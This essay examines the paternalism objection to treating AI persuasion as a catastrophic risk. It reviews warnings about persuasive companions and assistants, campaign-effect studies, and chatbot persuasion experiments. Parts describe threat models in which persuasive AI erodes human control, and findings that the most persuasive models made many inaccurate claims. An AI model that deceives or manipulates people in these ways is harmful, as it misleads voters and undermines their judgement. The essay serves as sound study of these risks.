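# The paternalism critique of treating AI persuasion as a catastrophic risk

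## The warnings about AI persuasion and the objection to them

Some researchers, companies and governments warn that AI systems able to change people's minds could cause catastrophic harm, meaning harm large enough to justify special precautions. Proponents of the paternalism critique object that those who give this warning wrongly assume people cannot judge arguments, and that the warning invites somebody else to judge for them. The dispute is partly about how easily people change their minds, partly about what adults owe one another, and partly about free speech.

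To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a voter who believes that the rich should pay more tax spends an evening with a chatbot built to argue the other side. She thinks over its arguments about growth and public revenue and becomes much less sure of her view. The philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) discusses a similar case in *Sophistry on steroids?* and finds nothing irrational in it, because the voter adjusted her opinion in response to new arguments. Such a change of mind is plausible. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

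Much of the argument over AI persuasion comes from writers having different victims in mind. If the chatbot's arguments were honest, it is hard to say how they harmed the voter. If its figures were invented, its builder deceived her, but that kind of wrong is not new. Other people might have more to complain of, because one company could hold the same conversation with ten million voters and create a problem for the country that no single conversation would cause. In the most far-reaching warnings, the victims include people who have never spoken to a chatbot.

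Persuasion, in the broad sense that suits this debate, is any attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or actions by communication. It includes rational persuasion, which works only by giving people reasons and evidence they can assess, and manipulation, which works by deceiving people or getting around their reasoning (philosophers dispute the exact boundary). McKenna uses the word more narrowly, for intentional influence without coercion or manipulation. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, do not require intention and count any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They have in mind cases like that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that LaMDA, a conversational model he was examining, was sentient, though nobody at Google had wanted the model to convince him of that.

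Autonomy is a person's capacity and right to form beliefs and make decisions by their own reasoning. Paternalism is interference with a person's choices, without their consent, for that person's own good, as when a law makes drivers wear seat belts. Both sides appeal to autonomy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat online manipulation as a harm to autonomy. Critics of paternalism say that shielding people from arguments when they haven't asked for protection also harms their autonomy.

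### From persuasion to catastrophe

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, published an early and detailed version of the warning in 2021, drawing heavily on ideas from fellow researcher Carl Shulman. She begins sceptically, writing that the effects of persuasion through social media are probably overblown and that political canvassing seems to change few minds. She also argues that ancestors whom any stranger could manipulate would have fared badly, so evolution should have left few easy tricks to find.

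Barnes suggests that AI might increase the time available for persuading each person. Partners and close friends probably shift people's opinions far more than leaflets do, but no campaign can give every voter a charming, opinionated friend. A company with a good enough chatbot perhaps could. Barnes imagines a companion that a user bonds with over months, and that then influences the user's opinions about as much as a charismatic spouse would. She also imagines an assistant that is reliable on everything the user can check, so the user sensibly comes to rely on it for things she can't check and lets it summarise the news. A much more persuasive system would be an AI avatar that half of people trust above all other sources for the next few days, even after being warned that it may lie and fake its evidence.

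Barnes gave the companion and the assistant each a 30% chance, and the avatar a 15% chance, of becoming technically possible well before AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning. She called these numbers "very made-up".

Barnes argues that highly persuasive AI could lead to catastrophe by strengthening ideologies. Religions and political movements that press their followers to convert others already tend to grow, but they pass on their doctrines imperfectly because children drift away from their parents' beliefs and inconvenient facts get in the way. Persuasive AI could remove many of those obstacles. Each group would then have a reason to keep its children away from every other group's AI, for fear of manipulation, and the groups would seal themselves off. At the extreme, she sees stable authoritarian rule, or isolated camps that can no longer cooperate or correct their moral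 mistakes. The worst damage would be indirect, because a society with such impaired judgement would be more likely to mishandle another technology that could destroy it. She guessed that the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the more standard one of AI systems pursuing their own goals, but still large enough to deserve work.

Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside are more concerned with who holds the power to persuade. They imagine a man who has just watched a political debate and gets a message from his virtual romantic partner asking what he thought of it. The conversation then drifts towards doubts about one of the candidates, in words tailored to him. Software could do this with millions of people at once, and Burtell and Woodside fear that mass opinion could swing too quickly for political institutions to adapt.

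They describe how humans could lose control if AI systems became more persuasive than 99% of humans. If most of society's persuasive power then lay in machines, people's beliefs would come to follow the machines' output. The few people who administer the systems might steer those beliefs. If nobody steered them deliberately, training for profit would still leave customers believing whatever made them more predictable and lucrative. False beliefs would also spread more easily, because a system could quickly invent an elaborate story to explain away any awkward fact. The public would lose part of its control over the future even though no machine had seized it.

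Much depends on that opening condition. Burtell and Woodside say AI might out-persuade people because it doesn't tire and can draft many replies and send the most effective one. They also say it might not, because it has no body language or first-hand experience and many people distrust new technology. None of these reasons is a measurement showing that AI could reach the 99% mark.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2024) warns of what he calls "hypersuasion", AI's pervasive ability to limit and shape people's capacity for free and independent decisions by subtly guiding their thoughts and emotions in directions set by algorithms. Recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, do much of what he describes. They can feed people news that confirms their prejudices and make one school, job or political outlook look more attractive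 than another. Campaigns can add individually targeted messages and deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings). In Floridi's view, the result is a fragmented public sphere and elections that have lost their integrity.

That would be grave, but much less severe than the permanent authoritarianism Barnes describes, and whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on where one sets the threshold. McKenna considers Floridi's position alarmist because the experiments McKenna reviews suggest that AI is about as persuasive as people are, and most attempts at persuasion have small effects. Floridi sees good uses of AI persuasion as well as bad ones. In another 2024 paper, he allowed that some erosion of autonomy might arguably benefit the person persuaded, a trade-off that opponents of paternalism reject.

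### The critique as a numbered argument

No single author appears to have published the paternalism critique in full. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. The warnings assume that ordinary people cannot assess arguments for themselves.
2. Ordinary people can assess arguments for themselves.
3. To act on the assumption that they cannot is to deny them the standing of competent adults.
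4. To call persuasion a catastrophic risk is to license exceptional measures against it, including limits on speech.

Therefore persuasion should not be classed as a catastrophic risk.

If people can assess arguments, the danger is smaller than the warnings suggest. The premises about standing and speech concern the drawbacks of acting on the warnings, which don't make the danger any smaller. A plague would be just as deadly if quarantine insulted the people confined. Someone who thinks AI will overwhelm most people's judgement can therefore accept the points about dignity and censorship and still call the risk catastrophic, though they would have to be much more careful about the remedy.

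Premise 1, about what the warnings assume, has some support in McKenna, who complains that many people worried about new technologies of persuasion depict humans as far more gullible than they are. But the premise fits Barnes poorly. She argues that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, and the user in her example trusts an imagined assistant because it has proved trustworthy wherever the user could test it, which is roughly how a careful person picks a doctor. The premise fits Burtell and Woodside a little better, since they worry at one point about a credulous user who fails to notice a model's plausible errors, but their fear of concentrated persuasive power does not depend on users being credulous.

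The evidence that people can assess arguments comes mainly from researchers who study media effects and reasoning. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) draw on communication studies, cognitive science and political science to argue that current fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Mercier, a psychologist, also helped develop the idea of epistemic vigilance, the mental habits by which people check whether a speaker is competent and honest. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the outsized effects many had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI.

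These arguments are about the size of an effect, so a good enough study that found a large enough effect would count against them. Experiments could not count in the same way against the claim that adults are entitled to make up their own minds. The evidence also bears more directly on misinformation and elections than on an AI companion that a user has trusted for two years. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, Felix Simon says that moral panics should not drive regulation. He also says that he and his co-authors do not mean to dismiss every concern about the technology, so it would be wrong to credit them with the whole critique.

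Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* accepts that AI persuades people but argues that elected leaders who violate the rule of law are a greater danger. The article also warns that alarm about AI could itself do harm, because people who come to believe that politicians are using AI to meddle in elections may lose trust in elections even where hardly any meddling takes place.

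Premise 3, on the standing of competent adults, belongs to moral philosophy, and the tax case gives it much of its appeal. Anyone who treats the voter as a victim implies that her new opinion isn't really her own. McKenna partly supports the premise, since he sees no reason why a belief should be less rational merely because software presented the argument for it. He also thinks people are hard to fool, but he doesn't draw the critique's conclusion. Building a leading language model takes enormous resources, so he worries that a handful of companies could flood public debate with arguments for whatever they favour, which would distort the debate even if every argument were a decent one.

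The premise about exceptional measures comes from advocates of free speech, who distrust official power over political argument. Some of the warnings propose the kind of power they distrust. *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, an article in Scientific American, imagines an automated campaign machine called Clogger and suggests, as one remedy, that election commissions ban or severely regulate such machines. It acknowledges that many leading academics think American free-speech tradition rules this out, but argues that the First Amendment need not automatically protect what a machine produces.

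Burtell and Woodside also consider banning AI persuasion, but see mostly problems with it. Almost anything can persuade somebody of something. They point out that the Thai government supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of Thailand. A ban without large loopholes would therefore have to cover a significant share of all AI. Another option they raise is to confine powerful systems to a few governments or companies thought to be responsible, but they note that countries would be unlikely to accept one another as trusted users. Such a rule would also give the power of persuasion to the sort of small group whose influence they fear.

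Barnes proposes limiting the time people spend with AI, banning manipulative systems or giving them warning labels, and letting individuals choose their own filters. Only some of these proposals restrict speech, and she is uneasy about official correction. She criticises fact-checking on social media because platforms took down posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In her pessimistic scenario, technology companies under public pressure to counter disinformation build what amount to persuasion machines, with experts and authorities deciding what people should believe.

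## How hard people are to fool

Most of the evidence that ordinary people can assess arguments for themselves comes from outside AI research. Psychologists have studied how listeners decide whom to believe, and political scientists have measured how many votes a campaign can change. Both have found that people are harder to influence than many who warn about propaganda assume. But the critique depends on people being good judges of arguments, and someone can be hard to influence without judging arguments well.

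### Checking what other people say

Humans depend so much on what others tell them that other people's lies and mistakes can mislead them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people therefore have mental mechanisms that keep communication worth the risk. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviews the experiments on these mechanisms and concludes that they work well.

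Suppose the chatbot in the tax example tells the voter that a country raised its top tax rate and then collected less revenue. If the claim doesn't fit what she already believes, she will tend to reject it. A good argument can still win her over, such as an account of how high earners moved their income abroad. She also considers whether the speaker is likely to know, so she trusts an economist more than a neighbour on this subject. She considers the speaker's motives too, and trusts the economist less if a candidate is paying him.

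The same checks allow people to learn. People quickly accepted the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died, as Simon and Altay point out, and they accept unintuitive facts about how continents formed because they trust scientists. Mercier calls these mechanisms "open vigilance" because they have to let good information in as well as keep bad information out.

In his book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier, like Barnes, argues from evolution that people must have such defences, but his argument starts from the claim that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If speakers could regularly mislead listeners in ways that harmed them, people who paid less attention would have done better, and over many generations humans would have stopped listening. Speakers would then have had no reason to talk. Since humans do listen to one another, listeners must have had some way of filtering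 what they heard. Because this argument is about averages, Mercier can allow that people often make mistakes while denying that they are strongly gullible, by which he means prone to accept harmful messages because they defer too much.

In a review of Mercier's book, Harkness (2020) highlights experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi that found trusting people harder to cheat than one might expect. The participants who trusted others most were also the best at working out who deserved it. Harkness's explanation is that people learn to judge by trusting others and sometimes being let down.

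People are also good, on average, at telling false news from true, according to an analysis that Altay co-wrote and that Simon and Altay cite. It covered studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, who erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Too much doubt can also do harm. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, describes a real candidate in the 2024 British general election who was accused of faking their candidacy because their profile picture looked as if AI software had edited it, and who received online abuse.

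People can reason well and still reach false beliefs if they have seen only selected evidence or trusted the wrong people, as the philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Williams is defending people against the charge that bad ideas infect them like viruses. But his defence is a problem for the critique, because it means that good judgement gives people little protection from whoever selects their evidence. The chatbot could persuade the tax voter with ten true figures and leave out the twenty that point the other way. Simon and Altay accept that language models can pick facts in this way to support dubious positions.

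### What political campaigns achieve

According to the Social Science Research Council's description of *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier holds that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion "fail miserably". American elections are a good test of this, because campaigns spend heavily (more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle) and researchers can choose at random which voters a campaign contacts.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, collected 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. Contact within two months of a general election raised support for the candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess was therefore that campaigns win over about one in 800 of the voters they contact, and the most optimistic estimate they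 thought the studies justified was one in 175.

Few earlier studies had precisely measured the effect of face-to-face conversation, though one would expect it to persuade best. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In the experiments, the organisation first enrolled voters in an online survey on dozens of subjects, to make them less likely to connect it with the canvass. Canvassers then made the case for a candidate to some of the people who answered the door and gave others an unrelated message. A later survey compared the two groups. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pooled effect was about a quarter of a percentage point against the candidate, well within the margin of error.

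These canvassers were competent. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. Campaigns over ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a law, also moved votes by about three points on average. Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the difference. In a general election, most voters can follow their party, and by the last weeks they have already heard all the information they care to remember. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help. Persuasion well before a general election could work, but the effect faded. A canvass in Ohio in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, and the gain had disappeared by election day.

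This is strong evidence that votes in general elections are hard to change, but weaker evidence that voters judge arguments well. A voter who sticks with her party whatever the canvasser tells her is hard to fool because no argument changes her vote, even a good one. And where campaigns did change votes, we cannot tell from the experiments whether they did it with good arguments or bad ones.

Simon and Altay cite evidence that bears more directly on judgement. In some studies, people stopped following their party when its position went too strongly against their own interests. In others, most people changed their minds after seeing a clear demonstration of the right answer to a logical or factual problem. Repetition also seems to have less effect than feared. Republicans who repeatedly heard Donald Trump's false statements became more likely to believe them, but Democrats became less likely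 to. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with very little effect.

Targeted political advertising has at best small effects in the research that Simon and Altay review in *Generative AI and elections*, and the benefit of tailoring a message shrinks after the first few facts about a voter. Data on voters is often incomplete or out of date, and voters dislike messages that are too obviously tailored to them. Many people still believe that campaigns could do much better with enough personal data. That belief probably owes a good deal to stories about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose targeting of voters supposedly helped decide the 2016 Brexit referendum and that year's American presidential election. Simon and Altay treat the firm's influence as an allegation. Some studies have also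 made targeting look more powerful by asking people how persuasive they found a message, which tends to produce much larger numbers than checking whether they changed their minds.

Kalla and Broockman's work comes partly from the same 2016 election. Working America found some groups of voters it could apparently persuade, but it had to run large experiments on the doorstep to identify them because data alone wasn't enough. This research makes a decisive effect unlikely, but it can't rule one out because none of it tested Cambridge Analytica's own messages.

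### The elections of 2024

Simon and Altay base their conclusion that AI did not upend the 2024 elections partly on counts of AI-generated falsehoods. They cite the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Researchers who examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. Meta reported that AI had produced less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's elections.

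*How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the Turing Institute's judgement that volumes of AI content in the United States were "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate". The News Literacy Project tracked false claims about the American election and found that about 6% of them used AI. Most of the rest relied on older tricks, such as attaching a false caption to a real photograph.

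These counts show how often people used AI to deceive voters and how far the deceptive content spread, but they are much weaker evidence of how well voters resisted it. Stockwell, who prepared the Institute's evidence for a parliamentary committee, gives two reasons why AI-generated falsehoods did not meaningfully affect election results. There were few of them, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message. Both reasons could hold even if voters were bad at spotting fakes.

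Simon and Altay argue that voters' demand for falsehood matters more than its supply. The internet already offers more falsehood than anyone could read, and the people who consume most of it tend to go looking for it. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording seemed to show the pro-European candidate committing electoral fraud. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia probably explain both why the recording spread and why he won, though some people treat the election as the first that a deepfake decided.

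That is plausible but hard to prove from a single election, and they say that researchers need much better data. They argue that if AI had swung large numbers of votes, there would be signs of it, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results, so they rule out large effects but not subtle ones. Research on covert influence operations is also incomplete. CREST's *Disinformation* reports that very few Americans see such material directly and that there is little direct evidence that it works, but adds that hardly anyone has studied these operations in places at war.

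Stockwell expects AI-generated falsehoods to be more likely to succeed in local elections than in national ones, because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers check local races. This fits what Kalla and Broockman found in Philadelphia.

### Why other people look gullible

According to Harkness, Mercier asks why so many writers have thought people gullible if they are so hard to fool, and observes that this belief goes back at least to Plato. Part of the answer may be the third-person effect, the tendency to think that propaganda, misinformation and even pornography influence other people much more than oneself. Simon and Altay suggest that this effect may explain why fear of AI in elections is so widespread. They cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content.

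Williams describes a related habit, in which people assume the truth about politics or religion is obvious and so suspect that anyone who disagrees is lying, mad or brainwashed. People who reason this way will think gullibility is widespread, whether or not it is.

The third-person effect is compatible with the warnings being right or wrong. Suppose everyone in a town thinks a campaign of lies would fool the neighbours but not them. They can't all be right, but they could be underestimating their neighbours, if the lies would fool hardly anyone, or overestimating themselves, if the lies would fool half the town. Finding out which is true requires measuring how far people actually change their minds, so the campaign experiments count for much more here than any diagnosis of why people worry.

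The effect is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how vulnerable others are. It should also trouble any official who wants to protect the public from arguments he feels safe reading himself. It is a weaker objection to warnings from people who count themselves among the vulnerable, such as Barnes's warning about an assistant that could mislead even a careful user.

### Whether the same defences would work against AI

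Mercier's evolutionary argument applies to the speakers that people's ancestors met, all of whom were human. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar that helped them when sweet food was scarce but harms them now that it is plentiful, and their habits of trust could go wrong in the same way. This objection refutes the claim that evolution guarantees people's safety from AI, but it does not show that their defences will fail. A voter can check a claim against what she already knows, whether a person or an AI makes it, and Yamagishi's findings suggest that people learn whom to trust partly from experience. People have also been wary of AI so far. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and only 7% used it for that.

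The worry becomes more serious given how people judge competence and motive. A person who patiently helps you for a year has given up a lot of time, so the patience is good evidence of goodwill. A machine's patience costs its owner very little, so it is almost no evidence of what the owner wants. Fluency can also mislead, because a person who can talk for an hour about tax law has usually studied it, while a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Simon and Altay expect people to keep liars in check, as they always have, by spreading word of who can't be trusted. That works less well if each user hears a different lie in a private conversation.

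Vigilance can fail among humans too. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community of believers who do not welcome dissent and seem to have given up their usual caution. Its possible explanations include biases and simple inattention.

Simon and Altay's best answer is to Barnes's fear of an AI companion with as much influence as a charismatic spouse. They find only limited evidence that people change their politics much to match a partner's. Couples mostly agree because people choose partners who already share their politics. If years of living with someone rarely convert a voter, a chatbot companion may not do so either. This is a good reply to the fear that companions will change people's party loyalties, but a weaker one to Barnes's assistant, which would influence what people believe on matters where they have no settled view and cannot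 check the answer. Simon and Altay expect people to trust language models more as the models become more accurate. That trust would usually be deserved, which would make it useful to a deceiver.

Small averages can also hide large effects on a few people. An average of 0.13 points could mean that everyone leaned very slightly towards a candidate, or that one voter in 800 switched sides and nobody else moved. Kalla and Broockman looked for kinds of voter who were reliably easier to persuade across elections and found no clear pattern, which counts against a large hidden group. But Working America's experiments seemed to find some persuadable voters. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman report that using these experiments to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than ordinary targeting. In the full paper, they warn that such results rest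 on stronger assumptions than their main experiments and could be flukes. The method was also so expensive and complex that only a rich, sophisticated campaign could use it. If AI made the conversations cheap, more campaigns could search for persuadable voters, but they would still have to get those voters' attention.

A small push can also matter when the person is not gullible. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* discusses Mercier's example of shoppers choosing between nearly identical brands of toothpaste. A shopper loses nothing by letting an advertisement decide, while the company may gain a great deal. The reviewer agrees that this is not gullibility but thinks it creates openings for manipulation. Voting may be similar. One vote rarely decides an election, so a voter's mistake does her little harm, and by Mercier's reasoning she has more cause to guard against beliefs that would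 harm her personally. In a close election, many such mistakes could harm everyone. The objection therefore works well for close contests and for the few people whom a chatbot badly misleads. These effects would lead to a catastrophe only if those few people were unusually powerful or the small pushes added up in one direction.

The AI systems available in 2024 were weaker than today's. Campaigns and their supporters mostly used them for memes, translations, satire and fake clips, so the election record contains little evidence about chatbots that argue with voters at length. Simon and Altay reply that better technology would not remove the main obstacles, because a message still has to reach busy people and come from someone they trust. They point out that a blurry phone video shared by the BBC carries more weight than a flawless one from a stranger. Their argument is convincing for material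 that campaigns send to people who didn't ask for it, but much less so for an assistant that people choose to consult, because it already has their attention and perhaps their trust. Later elections, including the American midterms due in November 2026, are a better test of stronger systems.

The canvassing results are harder to dismiss as out of date. In the last weeks of a general election, trained canvassers talked to voters at their doors about the issue those voters cared about most, and changed almost no votes. Anyone who expects AI to do better has to explain what advantage it would have over a canvasser. It might have more time, more facts available, and a listener who chose to talk to it. Randomized trials of chatbots have begun to measure how much the extra time and facts matter.

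## What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

Some of the first evidence that chatbots can change people's minds came from a 2024 study in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing and stories about vaccines, with people who believed them. Belief in the theories fell, and Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) describe the fall as durable in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The participants seem to have behaved as proponents of the paternalism critique would expect, giving up a false belief after hearing evidence.

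Costello and others have since reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites both this result and the earlier one. So a change of mind after a chat could reflect good or bad judgement, depending on what caused it.

In most of the later trials, researchers recruit people online and ask them to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The participants then chat by text with an AI system instructed to argue for the statement, and rate it again. A control group chats about something else or doesn't chat at all. The effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

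### How far one conversation moves people

The largest of these trials is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 language models argue with tens of thousands of British adults in more than 91,000 conversations on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that a system combining the best choices of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed.

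Larger models persuaded better, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training after the initial stage could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after that stage were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also improved a small, freely available model by having a second model choose the reply most likely to persuade from at least 12 options. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. If this result holds up, persuasive AI may be hard to confine to a few companies.

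GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more by chatting with them than with a 200-word message. Smaller studies had not found this advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two teams' results are closer on tailoring, which added less than half a point on average in the British trial. This counts against the fear that AI will find each voter's weak spot. But the British researchers gave the models only a few facts about each person and that person's stated reasons for their view. A companion that had known someone for two years, like the one Barnes imagines, would have much more information to use.

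Chatbots have moved opinions of candidates less than opinions of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Nature published in the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned about 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres took their 3.9-point figure for likely Trump voters from this experiment. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the overall effect at two to three points on the 100-point scale. Rand, who worked on both December studies, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Party labels may explain the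 difference, as Kalla and Broockman thought they did in their campaign experiments.

A candidate's average rating can rise without winning her any votes, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a chat with a chatbot that argued for her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 after a chat with one that argued for him. The effects were larger in Canada, where about 1,500 people took part. A chatbot for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, raised his share by 5.0 points, and one that used facts to argue for his Conservative opponent, Pierre Poilievre, raised Poilievre's by 7.2. These figures compare the same people before and after the chat, without a neutral control group, and the researchers had not planned the American analysis in advance.

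### Contests with human persuaders

A chatbot might change minds only because anyone who argued politely for ten minutes would. To find out, researchers have to compare it with people who are trying hard to persuade. Liu and colleagues (often cited under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author) did this in an experiment with 1,242 people. They made 354 of them persuaders, and the rest took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it when quiz takers followed their suggestions.

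Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When that answer was right, the rates were 88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for the humans. When it was wrong, they were 45.7% and 35.4%.

Some of the 45.7% of people who chose the wrong answer when Claude argued for it would have got the question wrong anyway, so that figure overstates how many Claude fooled. Adding the rates for honest and dishonest persuasion gives a better idea of its influence. If quiz takers had ignored their persuaders, the two rates would add up to 100%, since everyone has to pick either the right answer or the wrong one. They add up to 134% for Claude and about 120% for the human persuaders, so honest and dishonest persuasion together shifted answers by 34 points for Claude and about 20 for the humans.

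Claude's influence declined over repeated rounds, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable, which is what epistemic vigilance should produce. But Claude was arguing for wrong answers about half the time, so they had many errors to learn from. Barnes's assistant is right about everything the user can check, so the user would see no errors.

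In 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues ran a harder test, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers didn't tell those people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments used ten British policy questions. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

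| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best could win £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for luck.

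The humans matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, which eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. So a large part of AI's advantage over a canvasser seems to be the number of facts it can supply in the time available. The rules of the experiment increased that advantage, because the humans could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready answers might do better, and so might a friend, since everyone in the experiments was talking to a stranger.

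The canvassers' result shows why these trials shouldn't be compared directly with election campaigns. The British canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, while Working America's canvassers changed almost no votes in the last weeks of the 2016 election. The British canvassers may have had more effect because of the trial's conditions rather than greater skill. They discussed policies, not candidates, with people who had agreed to take part, and the researchers measured opinion straight away. The same conditions also raised the AI's measured effect. AI moved people nearly twice as far as professionals did in the same setting, but if professionals have a very small effect in a real campaign, twice that effect would still be small.

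In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Their conversations raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, raised it by 21.3 pence. The donations were real, though people may give more freely from a bonus than from their own money. If what the AI told them about the charity was true, giving more was a reasonable response to learning what the money would do.

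### Whether the facts were true

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) summarises both December studies as finding that AI persuades less by psychological manipulation than by making many factual claims. In the British trial, models told to give facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques from persuasion research, recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. In Canada, the chatbot for Poilievre added 7.2 points to his vote when it could use facts and only 2.5 when it had to avoid them.

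Many of the facts the models gave were false, which weakens this evidence for the critique. It otherwise looks good, because people who respond to facts are doing what competent judges should do. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from the 2025 trial and rated 81% of them accurate, but the share fell as the models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the conditions that persuaded best, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

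The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims gave no extra help once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims. Perhaps models made false claims because they ran short of true ones when they had to keep producing facts. A campaign that cared only about winning would have little reason to make its chatbot more accurate, because doing so might make it less persuasive.

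In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The accuracy scores need some caution because the AI model that assigned them, though it usually agreed with professional fact-checkers, sometimes marked a passage down for being one-sided. For example, it gave a passage praising Harris's transparency 0 out of 100, mainly for being subjective and biased. Some errors were clearer, such as a pro-Harris chatbot's claim that she supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, when she had already moved away from it. Because Harris had once supported the plan, a voter checking the claim from memory would probably have believed it.

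People in the 2026 experiments were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Those whose partner made many inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

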